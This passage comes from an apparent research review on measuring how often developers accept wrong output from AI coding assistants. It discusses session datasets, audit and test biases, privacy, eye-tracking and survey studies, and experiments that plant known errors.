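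Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, built the most detailed public collection of such traces. The September 2026 version holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories (a repository is a project's store of code), with more than 229,000 prompts. The researchers sort objections, which they call pushback, into three categories:

- **Correction:** the user supplies missing information or changes the agent's direction, for instance by pointing out that it edited the wrong file.
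- **Rejection:** the user refuses or undoes the work without giving a specific fix.
- **Failure report:** the user reports that the result doesn't work.

In Claude Code sessions, which make up about 69% of the collection, users pushed back in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in a further 4.5%.

These figures suggest that many users actively supervise their agents, but do not measure how often the output is wrong. The correction category includes changes of mind, such as when a user asks for tests and then decides to skip them. Failure reports come closest to identifying wrong output, but they cover only the failures that users noticed.

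The labels are also rough. Baumann and colleagues had a language model label each prompt based on its text and the conversation before it. On 100 prompts that two people had also labelled, the model was right about whether the user was pushing back 79% of the time, while the two people agreed 94% of the time. For the category, the figures were 67% and 89%. The researchers advise against taking the labels at face value.

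Their second measure compares the lines an agent wrote with the lines the developer committed. Developers committed 59.4% of all the lines that agents produced, and 65.4% of the lines still present when the agent had finished. The second figure is better for studying reliance because the first also counts lines that the agent wrote and then replaced itself, which are not evidence of the developer's judgement. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand and found that 92 of the deleted passages did not reappear in the commit in any form, so most deletions look like real rejections.

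In sessions where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 69.9% of its finished lines reached the commit, compared with 62.6% in sessions where the developer and the agent both wrote some. Baumann and colleagues say a similar gap in the other measure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Their security scan of the commits flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in the agent-written group and 0.15 in the shared group, which points towards less scrutiny. But a third of the findings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside automation scripts. Developers may also hand agents different kinds of work from the kinds they share with them.

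A more basic problem is the sample, which includes only developers who installed a logging tool, made by a company called Entire, and published their sessions with their code. About 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository. If a developer throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit and the session is left out, so the survival figures are probably too high. The figures also cover only the 47.7% of sessions that the researchers could match unambiguously to commits.

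The share of all agent-written lines that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in September. Agents may have improved over those months, but the number of repositories also more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Less careful checking would also have raised the share of lines committed.

### Failed sessions and frustrated prompts

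*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) includes the abandoned work that other logs can miss, such as runs that crashed and pull requests that nobody merged. The dataset covers 363,624 tasks in 40,565 repositories, from May 2025 to September 2026. Its records come from agents that run on GitHub's own servers, where anybody can view the sessions of a public project, and developers did not have to opt in.

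The 363,624 tasks contain 635,886 sessions. A session in AgentLogs is one run of the agent, roughly equivalent to a single turn in SWE-chat. By that measure, developers gave these agents fewer than two instructions per task on average, compared with about 13 per conversation in SWE-chat. They had far fewer occasions to object in the log, and may have objected in pull request comments or closed the request instead.

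Richards and colleagues did not label pushback or collect the commits, so a researcher would have to find disagreement in the prompts and the history of each pull request. Almost 30% of sessions began when someone mentioned the agent in a pull request comment, which might be a complaint or a request for something new. The sample is also limited. Copilot accounts for 98.8% of the runs whose agent is recorded, every project is public with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), and agents on developers' own machines do not appear.

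In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) tried to detect Google developers' dissatisfaction with an internal chat assistant from the tone of their prompts. They randomly sampled 372 developers who had made more than ten requests to the assistant over nine weeks, about 36,000 turns in all. A language model rated the sentiment of each prompt, and the researchers treated the rating as a measure of satisfaction with the assistant's previous answer. About 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. Developers had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in only 0.6% of turns.

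The ratings matched human judgement in 75% of the 150 turns that two of the researchers labelled. But both the ratings and the labels judged the developer's tone, not the code. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. Methods that look for complaints will miss the second case, which is the one that involves overreliance.

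Definitions probably account for much of the difference between Google's 7% and the 45.7% in SWE-chat. SWE-chat counts a calm instruction to use another file as a correction, even though its tone is neutral. The treatment of pasted error messages widens the gap. SWE-chat may count a pasted error as a failure report, whereas Nam and colleagues found that their model wrongly rated such messages as negative, so they removed the pasted errors and rated only the developer's own words. The tools and users also differed.

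How often people object depends on what the agent shows them. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan makes up 0.1% of the agents' actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. Similarly, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. An agent's overall approval rate would therefore depend largely on how many prompts of each kind it showed, and merging a pull request is another kind of decision.

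### What a log needs to measure overreliance

None of these datasets comes with what researchers need to calculate the false-acceptance rate (f):

| What the log must contain | Why |
|---|---|
| The output, with the request and the surrounding code | An assessor has to see the code and know what it was for |
| The version of the model, the tool and its settings | A change of model can otherwise look like a change in developers |
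| The decision, its time and what it covered | Accepting one word differs from accepting a file or a plan |
| Who or what made the decision | Automatic approvals are not human judgements |
| Later edits, over a fixed period | A mistake fixed in minutes differs from one that reaches customers |
| Ground truth for accepted and rejected outputs | The denominator of f includes the wrong outputs that developers turned down |

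Jiang and colleagues had most of these fields. Their log includes the preceding code, the suggestion, the time, the decision, the proportion of the suggestion accepted and some later edits. The company kept the model's version confidential, so the researchers used the editor's version as a stand-in. In AgentLogs, the model is missing for a quarter of sessions.

What gets logged as an event can also change without notice. Richards and colleagues found a spike in agent sessions in the two weeks starting in late November 2025, when 35,080 of 54,299 sessions were requests for code review. Sessions of this type are rare at other times, and the researchers suspect that GitHub briefly logged review requests as agent sessions. Someone who plotted only the totals could mistake the spike for growing enthusiasm for agents.

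It is getting harder to tell who decided to accept or reject output. In AgentLogs, a failed automated run or an alert, rather than a developer, started about 2% of sessions. A second model may approve an agent's actions, and an editor may mark changes as kept because the developer committed the file. If a log records all of these events as acceptances, f partly measures automated behavior rather than developers' decisions.

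The last row of the table is the hardest to fill and the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a company logs 10,000 outputs, of which developers accepted 8,000 and rejected 2,000. Experts assess a random 200 from each group. They find that 15 of the accepted outputs (7.5%) and 140 of the rejected ones (70%) are wrong. Scaled up, that makes 600 wrong outputs accepted and 1,400 rejected:

f = 600 ÷ (600 + 1,400) = 30%

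If the company had assessed only the accepted outputs, it would have known that 7.5% of them were wrong, but not whether developers had caught most of the assistant's mistakes or hardly any. Many tools discard rejected suggestions, so nobody can calculate f from their logs.

### Errors in the ground truth

Experienced developers can **audit** both accepted and rejected outputs, and can consider what the code was for. They still miss subtle bugs and disagree about borderline cases. When two of the SWE-chat researchers scored the success of 90 sessions from 0 to 100, they ranked the sessions fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.76), but their agreement on the actual scores was only moderate (0.50, where 1 is perfect). Auditors would probably agree more on a narrower question than success, such as whether the code is correct. They should work without knowing what the developer decided, because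 they may be inclined to agree with it.

Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimate of f, because most output is correct. Suppose the auditors in the example find every real mistake but also mark 5% of correct outputs as wrong. They would add 370 false alarms among the accepted outputs and 30 among the rejected ones, which would raise the estimate of f from 30% to 40% even though the developers had done nothing differently.

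**Tests** take little effort to run on thousands of outputs, but they can miss mistakes, as the agent's assertion about a price of 100 did. The mistakes that tests miss are also likely to be the ones that people miss, which biases f downwards. Suppose tests catch 90% of the wrong outputs that developers rejected, because those mistakes were blatant, and 40% of the wrong outputs that developers accepted. The company would count 1,260 rejected and 240 accepted wrong outputs, and would estimate f at 16% instead of 30%. The estimate would stay at 30% if the tests missed the same proportion in both groups, so the bias depends on whether tests and developers tend to miss the same mistakes.

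Tests can also fail correct code. For example, a test might check for a particular error message that the requirements don't specify. If the same agent wrote the code and the test, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

**Later defects** are harder to dismiss than an auditor's opinion because something has actually gone wrong, such as the online shop charging the wrong price. But rejected outputs never reach customers, so defect records can't supply the denominator of f. They can only be used to estimate how many accepted outputs were wrong, and they undercount those. A bug in the checkout page will surface within hours, but one in a yearly report may take a year to be found, or never be found. Someone also has to trace each defect back to a particular output, through edits by several people and agents, and decide whether the output was wrong when the developer accepted it or became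 wrong when the requirements changed.

Automated scanners, like the one Baumann and colleagues used, apply the same rules to every line. They detect only certain kinds of weakness and flag some harmless code, so a project can look dangerous just because it uses many outside automation scripts.

An organisation could combine these sources, for example by testing every output and auditing random samples of both accepted and rejected outputs, including some that passed the tests. The audit would show how much the tests miss in each group, so the organisation could correct its estimate, though this takes much more work than exporting an acceptance rate from a dashboard.

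### Consent, privacy and monitoring

The log fields needed to measure overreliance are also the most sensitive. Prompts and code can contain passwords, customer data and trade secrets, and timestamped accept and reject decisions show how a developer spent the day.

Researchers have protected developers' privacy in different ways. Sahoo and colleagues used data only from people who had agreed to share it, and Lightspeed removed personal information from requests and suggestions. Baumann and colleagues required developers to opt in, then used software to remove names, email addresses and passwords from the text. Relying on volunteers reduces accuracy, as the failures missing from Baumann and colleagues' data show.

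Richards and colleagues got a more complete picture by collecting public data. They left out names, email addresses and profile descriptions but kept usernames, so a reader can still connect a developer to their prompts and to an agent's failed attempts. GitHub's rules allow this, but developers who make a project public may not expect strangers to study how they give instructions to an agent.

Removing the text gives much stronger protection. Richards and colleagues describe a dataset of agent sessions from 43 developers. Its creators removed the prompts, the inputs to the agent's tools and the agent's output before publishing it. Researchers can use the remaining data to study computing costs, but they can't judge whether any of the code was correct.

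Consent means less inside a company, since an employee may not feel free to refuse an employer's request. Google's assistant collected its data automatically on the company's servers. Nam and colleagues consider this an advantage because it reduces the biases common in laboratory studies. That is a reasonable argument for research, but if managers used the same records, it would amount to monitoring. Al Awad and colleagues built a tool that tracked developers more closely. Every minute it recorded 35 measures of activity, such as typing speed and file edits, and a language model used a summary of them to infer whether the person was writing code or debugging. The nine participants had volunteered and given informed consent, and the researchers anonymised the logs.

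Replacing names with codes only partly protects developers' identities. To follow later edits, researchers have to link the log to the project's version history, which normally names the author of every change. In a team of six, working hours and file names may be enough to identify someone.

Scoring individuals also has practical problems. The estimate of Ana's false-acceptance rate was still very uncertain after 20 wrong outputs, so a ranking of her team would be mostly noise. Scoring would also change the behaviour it was meant to measure. Developers who knew that their manager counted accepted mistakes could lower their count by rejecting more output, right and wrong, or by retyping suggestions instead of pressing Tab. If the manager instead rewarded high acceptance as a sign of enthusiasm for AI, they could press Tab and delete the code afterwards.

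A company that wants to know whether a tool or a training course reduces overreliance can use pooled figures and withhold individual records from managers. It can audit a sample, store the verdicts and delete the code and prompts. Developers could still see their own results. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, a 2025 review, describes a test in which a dashboard showing people their own Copilot acceptance rate helped them match their expectations to what the assistant could do. A personal false-acceptance rate would be more useful to them, if the company had the ground truth to calculate it.

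## How to tell whether developers checked the output

Suppose two developers accept `return price - percent` for the discount function. One first tries it with a price of 100 and a discount of 10% and gets the right answer, 90. The other presses Tab without reading the line. The log contains the same accept event for both, and both acceptances raise the false-acceptance rate (f). But the first developer needs to choose better test cases, while the second needs to start reading the code. A company cannot tell from the false-acceptance rate alone which kind of help to offer, so researchers measure checking separately, using logs, recordings and developers' own accounts.

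### Time, files and tests

The easiest thing to measure is the time between a suggestion appearing and the developer accepting it. In the example log from the previous section, this was 1.2 seconds. An experienced developer could read one short line in that time, but nobody could read sixty. A very short time can therefore rule out careful reading of a long suggestion. Developers who take longer haven't necessarily read the suggestion, because they may have been confused or answering a message. A quick decision can also reflect expertise, for instance if the developer was about to type the same line.

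Timing is harder to interpret when developers use agents. A developer who watched the agent make each edit may need only a few seconds to check the finished diff, while another may leave the diff open for an hour without looking at it.

A log of which changed files a developer opened can show that they never saw some of the code. Of the 14 developers whom Latif and colleagues watched, three read every generated file before running anything. Two others judged the work almost entirely by how the application looked and behaved, and did not read the source code. Such a log could probably have distinguished these two groups. But a developer can open a file and scroll past the faulty line, or read the change on GitHub's website, which the editor's log would not record.

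Logs can also record when tests ran and whether they passed. They need to include who started each run, because agents often run tests themselves, and those runs are no evidence that the developer checked anything. A passing test may also prove little, as with the agent's assertion about a price of 100.

Many people check code without using tests. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), researchers who write code, most of them at American universities, described one recent task they had done with AI. Of 506 accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code and only 2.8% mentioned a test suite. A count of test runs would have missed most of the checking these people described.

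### Screen recordings and eye tracking

A screen recording shows what developers did between logged events. Researchers can label each stretch by activity, such as reading a suggestion, writing code or running the program, then add up the time spent on each. The categories need to be narrow enough to separate checking from repair. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which developers spent more than half their time evaluating and editing AI output, but this combined figure doesn't show how long they spent checking. Labelling is also slow, and the labeller has to guess what a developer is doing while the screen is still.

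Other signals can help researchers guess whether developers checked the output. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2026), developers at the software company SAP worked on assigned tasks with and without Copilot. The researchers recorded their screens, mouse movements and typing, and the developers wore wristbands that measured physical signs of stress and effort. After each task, the developers rated their workload and then watched a one-minute relaxation video so that strain would not carry over into the next task. These data can show that a task was demanding, but the effort could have come from checking the output carefully or from struggling with the tool.

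Eye tracking shows which part of the screen a person is looking at. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files presented as pull requests. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an AI tool called CodeForgeAI and included the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The tool was fictional, and people had written all the code. Each passage carried the label for only some participants, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code.

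Khojah and colleagues measured fixations, in which the eye rests on one point for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the quick jumps between fixations. Total fixation time shows how long someone looked at a passage. They took short saccades as a sign of detailed, line-by-line reading and long ones as a sign of skimming.

People looked at code for longer when it had the AI label. The label added about 5 seconds to the 15-second average for one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference for very short passages. The length of the jumps their eyes made did not detectably change, so the researchers concluded that reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but were no more thorough.

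That conclusion relies heavily on jump length. A reviewer who reads a function line by line twice makes jumps of the same length as one who reads it once, but has arguably checked it more thoroughly. The label also highlighted the code and displayed a prompt, which 14 participants said they used in their review. Some spent time checking the code by looking back and forth between it and the prompt to see whether they matched.

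The study also does not show whether the extra time helped, because the researchers put mistakes in the files but did not score whether participants found them. They cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, though people may also look longer at a line because they have already noticed something wrong with it.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues had earlier tracked developers' eyes as they validated and repaired code that Copilot had actually generated. According to Khojah and colleagues, developers who knew the code came from AI searched more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues add that these developers had a higher mental workload. Both eye-tracking studies suggest that people put more effort into code they believe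 is AI-generated, at least when they know researchers are watching.

### Thinking aloud

Eye tracking can't show what a developer concluded from looking at the code, but in a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking as they work. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) used this method at Saarland University in Germany to compare working with Copilot and working with another person.

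In one study, 19 computer science students were randomly assigned to two groups. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with an early version of Copilot that made suggestions in the editor but had no chat. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Partners talked to each other, and the students working alone thought aloud.

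The researchers divided the transcripts into episodes, each of which began when someone needed or offered a piece of knowledge, and classified how each episode ended. In an "assimilation" ending, the person showed that they understood, for example by putting the explanation in their own words. In a "trust" ending, the person accepted the contribution without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

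The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot as in the pairs. Students often accepted Copilot's suggestions with little scrutiny, assuming the code would work. But Copilot also reminded some of them of steps they might have missed, such as saving a change to the database.

The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated the 336 episodes as independent when they came from only 13 sessions, so a few especially trusting students could have produced much of the gap. People also talk differently when they are alone. Someone who understands a line may just say "fine" if there is no partner to ask "why?" and draw out an explanation that counts as understanding. The researchers also did not classify episodes by whether the code was right, so some of the episodes that ended in trust may have been appropriate reliance.

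Latif and colleagues tested understanding more directly by asking developers, midway through each session, to explain, fix or change part of the application they were building. Three who had written the critical code went straight to the right file, and three others could not find it. Two more found it just as quickly despite having typed almost none of the code, because their teams' standing instructions had made the agent use a structure they already knew. A developer who finds the right file quickly may therefore not have read the code in it.

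### What developers say they do

Surveys can reach far more people than recorded sessions, but their results depend heavily on the question asked. In Latif and colleagues' survey of 116 developers, 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Another 44.8% said they read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% said they skimmed it or ran it immediately.

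People who said they read code more carefully were less likely to say they accept it because it "looks right". The correlation was strong (−0.68), but the two questions were about nearly opposite habits, so it partly shows that people answered consistently.

Careful reading correlated less strongly (−0.53) with how often people had accepted code that later turned out to be buggy. This result is more informative, although it covers only the bugs that people eventually noticed. Latif and colleagues also warn that generally conscientious people may give better answers to all such questions. Careful reading didn't catch every bug. Because 99.1% of respondents had accepted a subtle bug at least once, at least 28 of the 29 who read every line must have done so.

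*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like much more diligent behaviour. Of the 137 developers surveyed, 89.8% said they always (55.5%) or often (34.3%) verified AI-generated code before using it.

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Latif and colleagues | How carefully do you read AI-generated code before running it? (paraphrased) | 25.0% thoroughly read every line |
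| Jahan and colleagues | "How often do you verify AI-generated code before using it?" | 89.8% always or often |
| O'Brien and colleagues | How did you decide whether one recent AI output was acceptable? (paraphrased) | 19.4% mentioned reading the code |

The first two results could both be true of the same people. A developer who runs the discount function once has verified it in some sense without reading every line. Running the code and looking at the output was the most common method in Latif and colleagues' survey, at 73.3%. The two results also concern different points in time. Someone who runs the code and then reads it before committing has verified it before using it, but has not read it before running it. A question about how often developers check code also doesn't measure how thoroughly they check it, so a person who always takes a quick glance can honestly answer "always".

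People describe their habits inconsistently even within one survey. Jahan and colleagues also gave respondents a list of validation methods, and 10.2% ticked "rarely validate", though only 3.6% had answered "rarely" or "never" when asked how often they verified code. At least nine people therefore said both that they verified code at least sometimes and that they rarely validated it. People may also judge other developers' habits more harshly than their own, since 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing, although a statement containing "may" is easy to agree with.

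Sampling probably explains less of the gap. Both surveys recruited volunteers in Bangladesh through professional networks and social media. Latif and colleagues' respondents seem to have been more experienced: about 35% had programmed for at least eight years, while 32% of Jahan and colleagues' respondents had at least six years in software development. In Latif and colleagues' survey, about half of those with at least eight years' experience read every line, compared with about one in nine of those with less. The difference in experience should therefore have made their sample look more careful than Jahan and colleagues', not less. Because neither sample was random, neither percentage is a good estimate for developers in general.

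The answer format also matters. On a list of methods, 78.1% of Jahan and colleagues' respondents ticked "manual code review", whereas only 19.4% of the accounts O'Brien and colleagues collected with a blank box mentioned reading the code. People who see a list are reminded of methods and may tick everything they ever do, so the list probably overstates how often they read any particular output. The blank box probably leads to an underestimate, because people write down what comes to mind and O'Brien and colleagues counted only methods that were explicitly mentioned.

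In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, 28.7% of the researchers said they regularly used unit tests (tests of small pieces of a program), but only 2.8% mentioned a test suite when describing a specific AI task. Some of those tasks, such as changing the colours of a chart, hardly needed one. Still, a survey about general habits would have given a poor picture of how these researchers checked a particular output.

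The researchers also rated their confidence in evaluating the AI's output. This confidence was not reliably related to the checking methods they reported, but it was related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. Asking developers whether they feel able to judge the code therefore can't replace asking what they did to check it.

### Comparing logs with self-reports

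Sergeyuk and colleagues compared logs of what developers did in JetBrains code editors with what developers said in a survey. The logs, which include the delete and undo counts mentioned earlier, covered 800 people from October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used JetBrains's AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half had never used it. The survey asked 62 developers who used AI how their work had changed.

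| Logged action | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users | Survey answers on a related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 | Editing own code: 43.5% more, 50% no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 | Code quality: 48.4% better, 9.7% worse |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | Switching between tasks: 25.8% more, 21% less, 53.2% no change |

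Sergeyuk and colleagues conclude that AI changes developers' work in ways they often don't notice. This is plausible, but the researchers did not match survey respondents to people in the logs, so they cannot compare anyone's answers with that person's behaviour. A minority of users can also sharply raise the average number of deletions while half of all users correctly report no change.

The two sources sometimes measured different things. The survey defined context switching as "switching between different tasks or thought processes", while the logs counted returns to the editor window. A developer who looks up one function in a browser has switched windows but is still on the same task.

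Starting the debugger, a tool for running a program step by step, is the closest of these logged actions to a measure of checking, though none measures it directly. AI users typed more each month (587 extra characters, compared with 75 for non-users) but did not start the debugger more often. They may have checked each line less or in other ways, or their code may have needed less debugging. The groups are also hard to compare because AI users were more active in general, and some "non-users" may have been copying code from ChatGPT in a browser.

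Khojah and colleagues had better data for this comparison because they interviewed the same people whose eyes they had tracked. Twenty of the 32 said the AI label had not changed how they reviewed the code, but they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. One test manager reported paying little attention to AI-labelled code unless there was time to spare, but the recording showed the manager spending more time on the labelled passages. People can therefore understate their checking as well as exaggerate it.

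A company could make a similar comparison without an eye tracker. It could occasionally ask developers which files they read, just after they accept a change, and compare their answers with a log of the files they opened. Developers would be less likely to forget what they read than if they were asked about the past year.

### When little checking means overreliance

Little checking leads to overreliance only if developers accept wrong output, and skipping a check can be sensible when the mistakes it would prevent don't justify the effort.

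Which outputs developers check can matter more than how many they check. Suppose Cara and Dan each see 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Cara reads only the 30 that affect payments or customers' data, which include 15 of the wrong ones. She catches 12 of those and accepts the other 8 wrong outputs, so her f is 40%. Dan skims all 100, catches 8 mistakes and accepts 12, so his f is 60%. A researcher who had only a log of the files they opened would probably conclude that Dan was much more careful.

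Checking doesn't always lead to rejection. One developer noticed a possible problem in the code but accepted it because the team had already paid for the tokens, so more reading would not have prevented that decision.

To find out how far checking reduces overreliance, researchers need to record whether developers checked each output and whether it was correct. They could compare f for the outputs that developers read closely and the ones they didn't. However, developers tend to look harder at code that seems suspicious, and the mistakes in such code may be easier to spot. The comparison would therefore make close reading look more effective than it is. Researchers could avoid this by choosing at random which outputs to ask developers to read closely.

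## Experiments that plant known errors

The most direct way to measure the false-acceptance rate (f) is to show developers mistakes that researchers planted. For example, researchers could ask 100 developers to write the discount function, have the assistant suggest `return price - percent` to each, and count how many accept it. If 30 do, f for this mistake is 30%. Nobody has to audit the line afterwards, because the researchers already know it is wrong.

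### The cost of waiting for real mistakes

Researchers can get the same figure from a log of ordinary work only if the log contains enough wrong outputs and somebody finds them. If 2% of an assistant's outputs are wrong, experts have to audit 5,000 outputs to find 100 errors. At 10 minutes per output, that takes more than 800 hours. If developers accepted 30 of those 100 errors, the true f could still be anywhere from about 21% to 40%.

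Auditors' false alarms also distort f much more when errors are this rare. If auditors wrongly marked 5% of the 4,900 correct outputs as faulty, they would add 245 false alarms to the 100 real errors. If developers had accepted 90% of those 245 outputs, the company would estimate f at 73% instead of 30%.

Planting errors avoids both problems, but it only measures how often people accept those particular errors in that experiment. How well the result predicts what they would do at work depends on the experiment's design.

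### Choosing the errors

Researchers learn little from planted errors that everybody catches or that no reasonable check would reveal. They also have to confirm that each planted error makes the output wrong.

Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, automated this step for 917 students on an introductory programming course. The students described each task in words, and a language model wrote the code. If the code passed hidden tests, the software prompted the same model to insert a realistic bug. The model produced five faulty versions, and the student saw the first one that compiled but failed the tests. One typical bug counted each negative number twice, and another started a loop one place too far along. The method produced 440 distinct bugs for five tasks. It failed in about 7% of turns, and the student saw correct code.

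The students also encountered natural bugs, which the model had made itself, in code that failed the tests from the start. When the first bug in a session was planted, they fixed it on the next attempt 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for natural bugs. Students who edited the code by hand typically changed 4 characters to fix a planted bug and 24 to fix a natural one. Pădurean and colleagues do not treat this as a fair comparison of difficulty, because the planted bugs were in otherwise correct code, while the natural ones often came from an unclear prompt.

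These figures measure repair rather than detection, because the students knew that the code was likely to contain mistakes and could see when it had failed a test. A one-character slip can be quick to fix but hard to notice. Still, the gap suggests that small changes to correct code are a poor substitute for mistakes that come from misunderstanding the task. To study how developers handle an assistant's usual errors, researchers would do better to collect real ones from bug reports and failed tests and show them to new participants.

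Requiring every planted bug to fail the tests also has a drawback, because developers who can run the same tests will catch every bug that way. The faulty discount function is a better choice because it passes the agent's assertion about a price of 100 but fails a hidden assertion about a price of 50.

### Right outputs, order and purpose

If every output in an experiment is wrong, a developer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore also need to include correct outputs, so they can count false alarms (correct outputs that developers reject).

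Suppose two developers each see 10 wrong outputs and 40 right ones, and each rejects 7 of the wrong ones. Both accept 30% of the wrong outputs, so f is 30% for each. One also rejects 2 of the right outputs, while the other rejects 28. The second developer rejects 70% of both kinds and so shows no ability to tell right from wrong. Researchers could not detect this without the 40 right outputs. They can use f and the rate of rejecting right outputs to calculate d′ and the criterion.

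The proportion of wrong outputs also affects behaviour. If half of the outputs are wrong, developers will soon notice and start checking everything, so f will probably be lower than it would be at work. A more realistic 2% would mean showing each developer 49 right outputs for every wrong one. About 10% is a compromise, although participants would still spend most of their time on outputs that can't be used to measure f.

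Researchers should randomise the order of the tasks so that the planted errors don't all appear when developers are fresh or when they are tired. They should also randomise which tasks contain errors. If the discount function is always wrong and the login page is always right, a difference in acceptance might arise only because people find login pages harder to judge. Giving half of the developers the correct version of each task and the other half the faulty version removes that problem.

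Participants usually know that they are in a study, but they shouldn't know that it is about overreliance, or they will check the assistant's output more than usual. Researchers can tell them something true but incomplete, for example that the study is about how people use coding assistants.

### Stakes and debriefing

A developer who misses a bug at work may have to fix it late at night, but participants in an experiment usually get the same payment even if they skip the checks. Researchers can pay a bonus for good decisions, and in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, overreliance fell when correct answers earned more. The bonus has to reward accepting correct output as well as rejecting wrong output, or participants could earn the most by rejecting everything.

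Afterwards, researchers should tell participants which outputs were wrong, because a developer might otherwise go back to work believing that faulty code is a good way to do the job. They should also explain why they hid the study's purpose and let participants withdraw their data. In the same conversation, researchers can ask whether participants guessed the purpose and whether they noticed each error before accepting it, which researchers cannot tell from f alone.

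### Reviewers who start from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and varied the help that reviewers received. They based the faults on a published classification of what reviewers find in practice. Most, such as duplicated code or a comment that didn't match the code, made the programs harder to maintain. The rest (22% in the Java programs and 36% in the Python ones) made the program do the wrong thing. The researchers avoided faults that were very easy to spot, such as those that crash the program.

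The 29 participants had an average of 11 years' programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers. They completed 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions:

- **Manual:** the reviewer had no AI help.
- **Automated:** the reviewer started from a review written by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, change or delete its comments.
- **Complete:** the reviewer started from a review that pointed out every planted fault. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told participants that an AI had generated it.

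| | Manual | Automated | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults reported | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues of any kind reported per review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review reported significantly more issues, but not more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for the other issues ChatGPT raised. ChatGPT's review therefore led people to report more minor problems without finding more of the serious ones.

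Starting from an AI review also changed where people looked, judging by the lines they commented on. A typical review covered about the same number of lines in each condition, but reviewers who worked alone chose different parts of the program, while those who started from an AI review tended to stay with the lines it had flagged. Teams assign two people to a change partly so that one will notice what the other misses, and they get less of that benefit if both start from the same AI review.

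ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average. If reviewers had then found half of the remaining faults, as they might have done unaided, the final reviews would have covered about 71%, but they covered 50%. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the AI review discouraged people from searching further, and they recommend showing it only after the reviewer has finished. That is a sensible precaution, but part of the shortfall may be because ChatGPT mostly found faults that people would have found anyway.

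The researchers acknowledge that the experiment is too small to show whether starting from ChatGPT's review changes a reviewer's chance of finding a planted fault. Their statistical model estimates an effect of almost exactly zero, with a wide margin of error. If an unaided reviewer has a 50% chance of finding a fault, the result is consistent with a chance of anywhere from about 33% to 66% for a reviewer who starts from ChatGPT's review.

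The experiment also does not give a false-acceptance rate for the AI's comments, because the researchers did not plant any false ones. Participants kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. In the complete condition, reviewers kept almost every comment about a planted fault, all of which were correct, but a reviewer who kept them all without reading them would have done equally well. Adding a few comments about faults that didn't exist would have shown how many reviewers were checking.

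Counts of false alarms can be wrong, because a participant who rejects code that the researchers believe is right may be correct. In the manual reviews, the programs had four planted faults on average, but unaided reviewers reported 7.7 issues, even though two of the researchers and a professional developer had reviewed the original programs beforehand. Some of the extra issues were matters of taste, but the outside developers gave them an average severity of 1.8, so others were probably real.

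AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested review agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best agent caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% five months earlier. Someone who checks only the code such an agent flags will still miss more than a quarter of the bugs, but fewer than Tufano and colleagues' participants missed. A better agent may also give people less reason to look elsewhere, and only a new experiment could show which effect is larger.

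### Insecure suggestions

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether developers would accept code with known security flaws. Thirty professional developers from three companies each worked on three short Python tasks in random order: encrypting social security numbers, looking up students in a database and finding the internet address of a website. Ten developers had a tool that generated a block of code from a description, ten had a tool that completed code as they typed, and ten had no AI tool.

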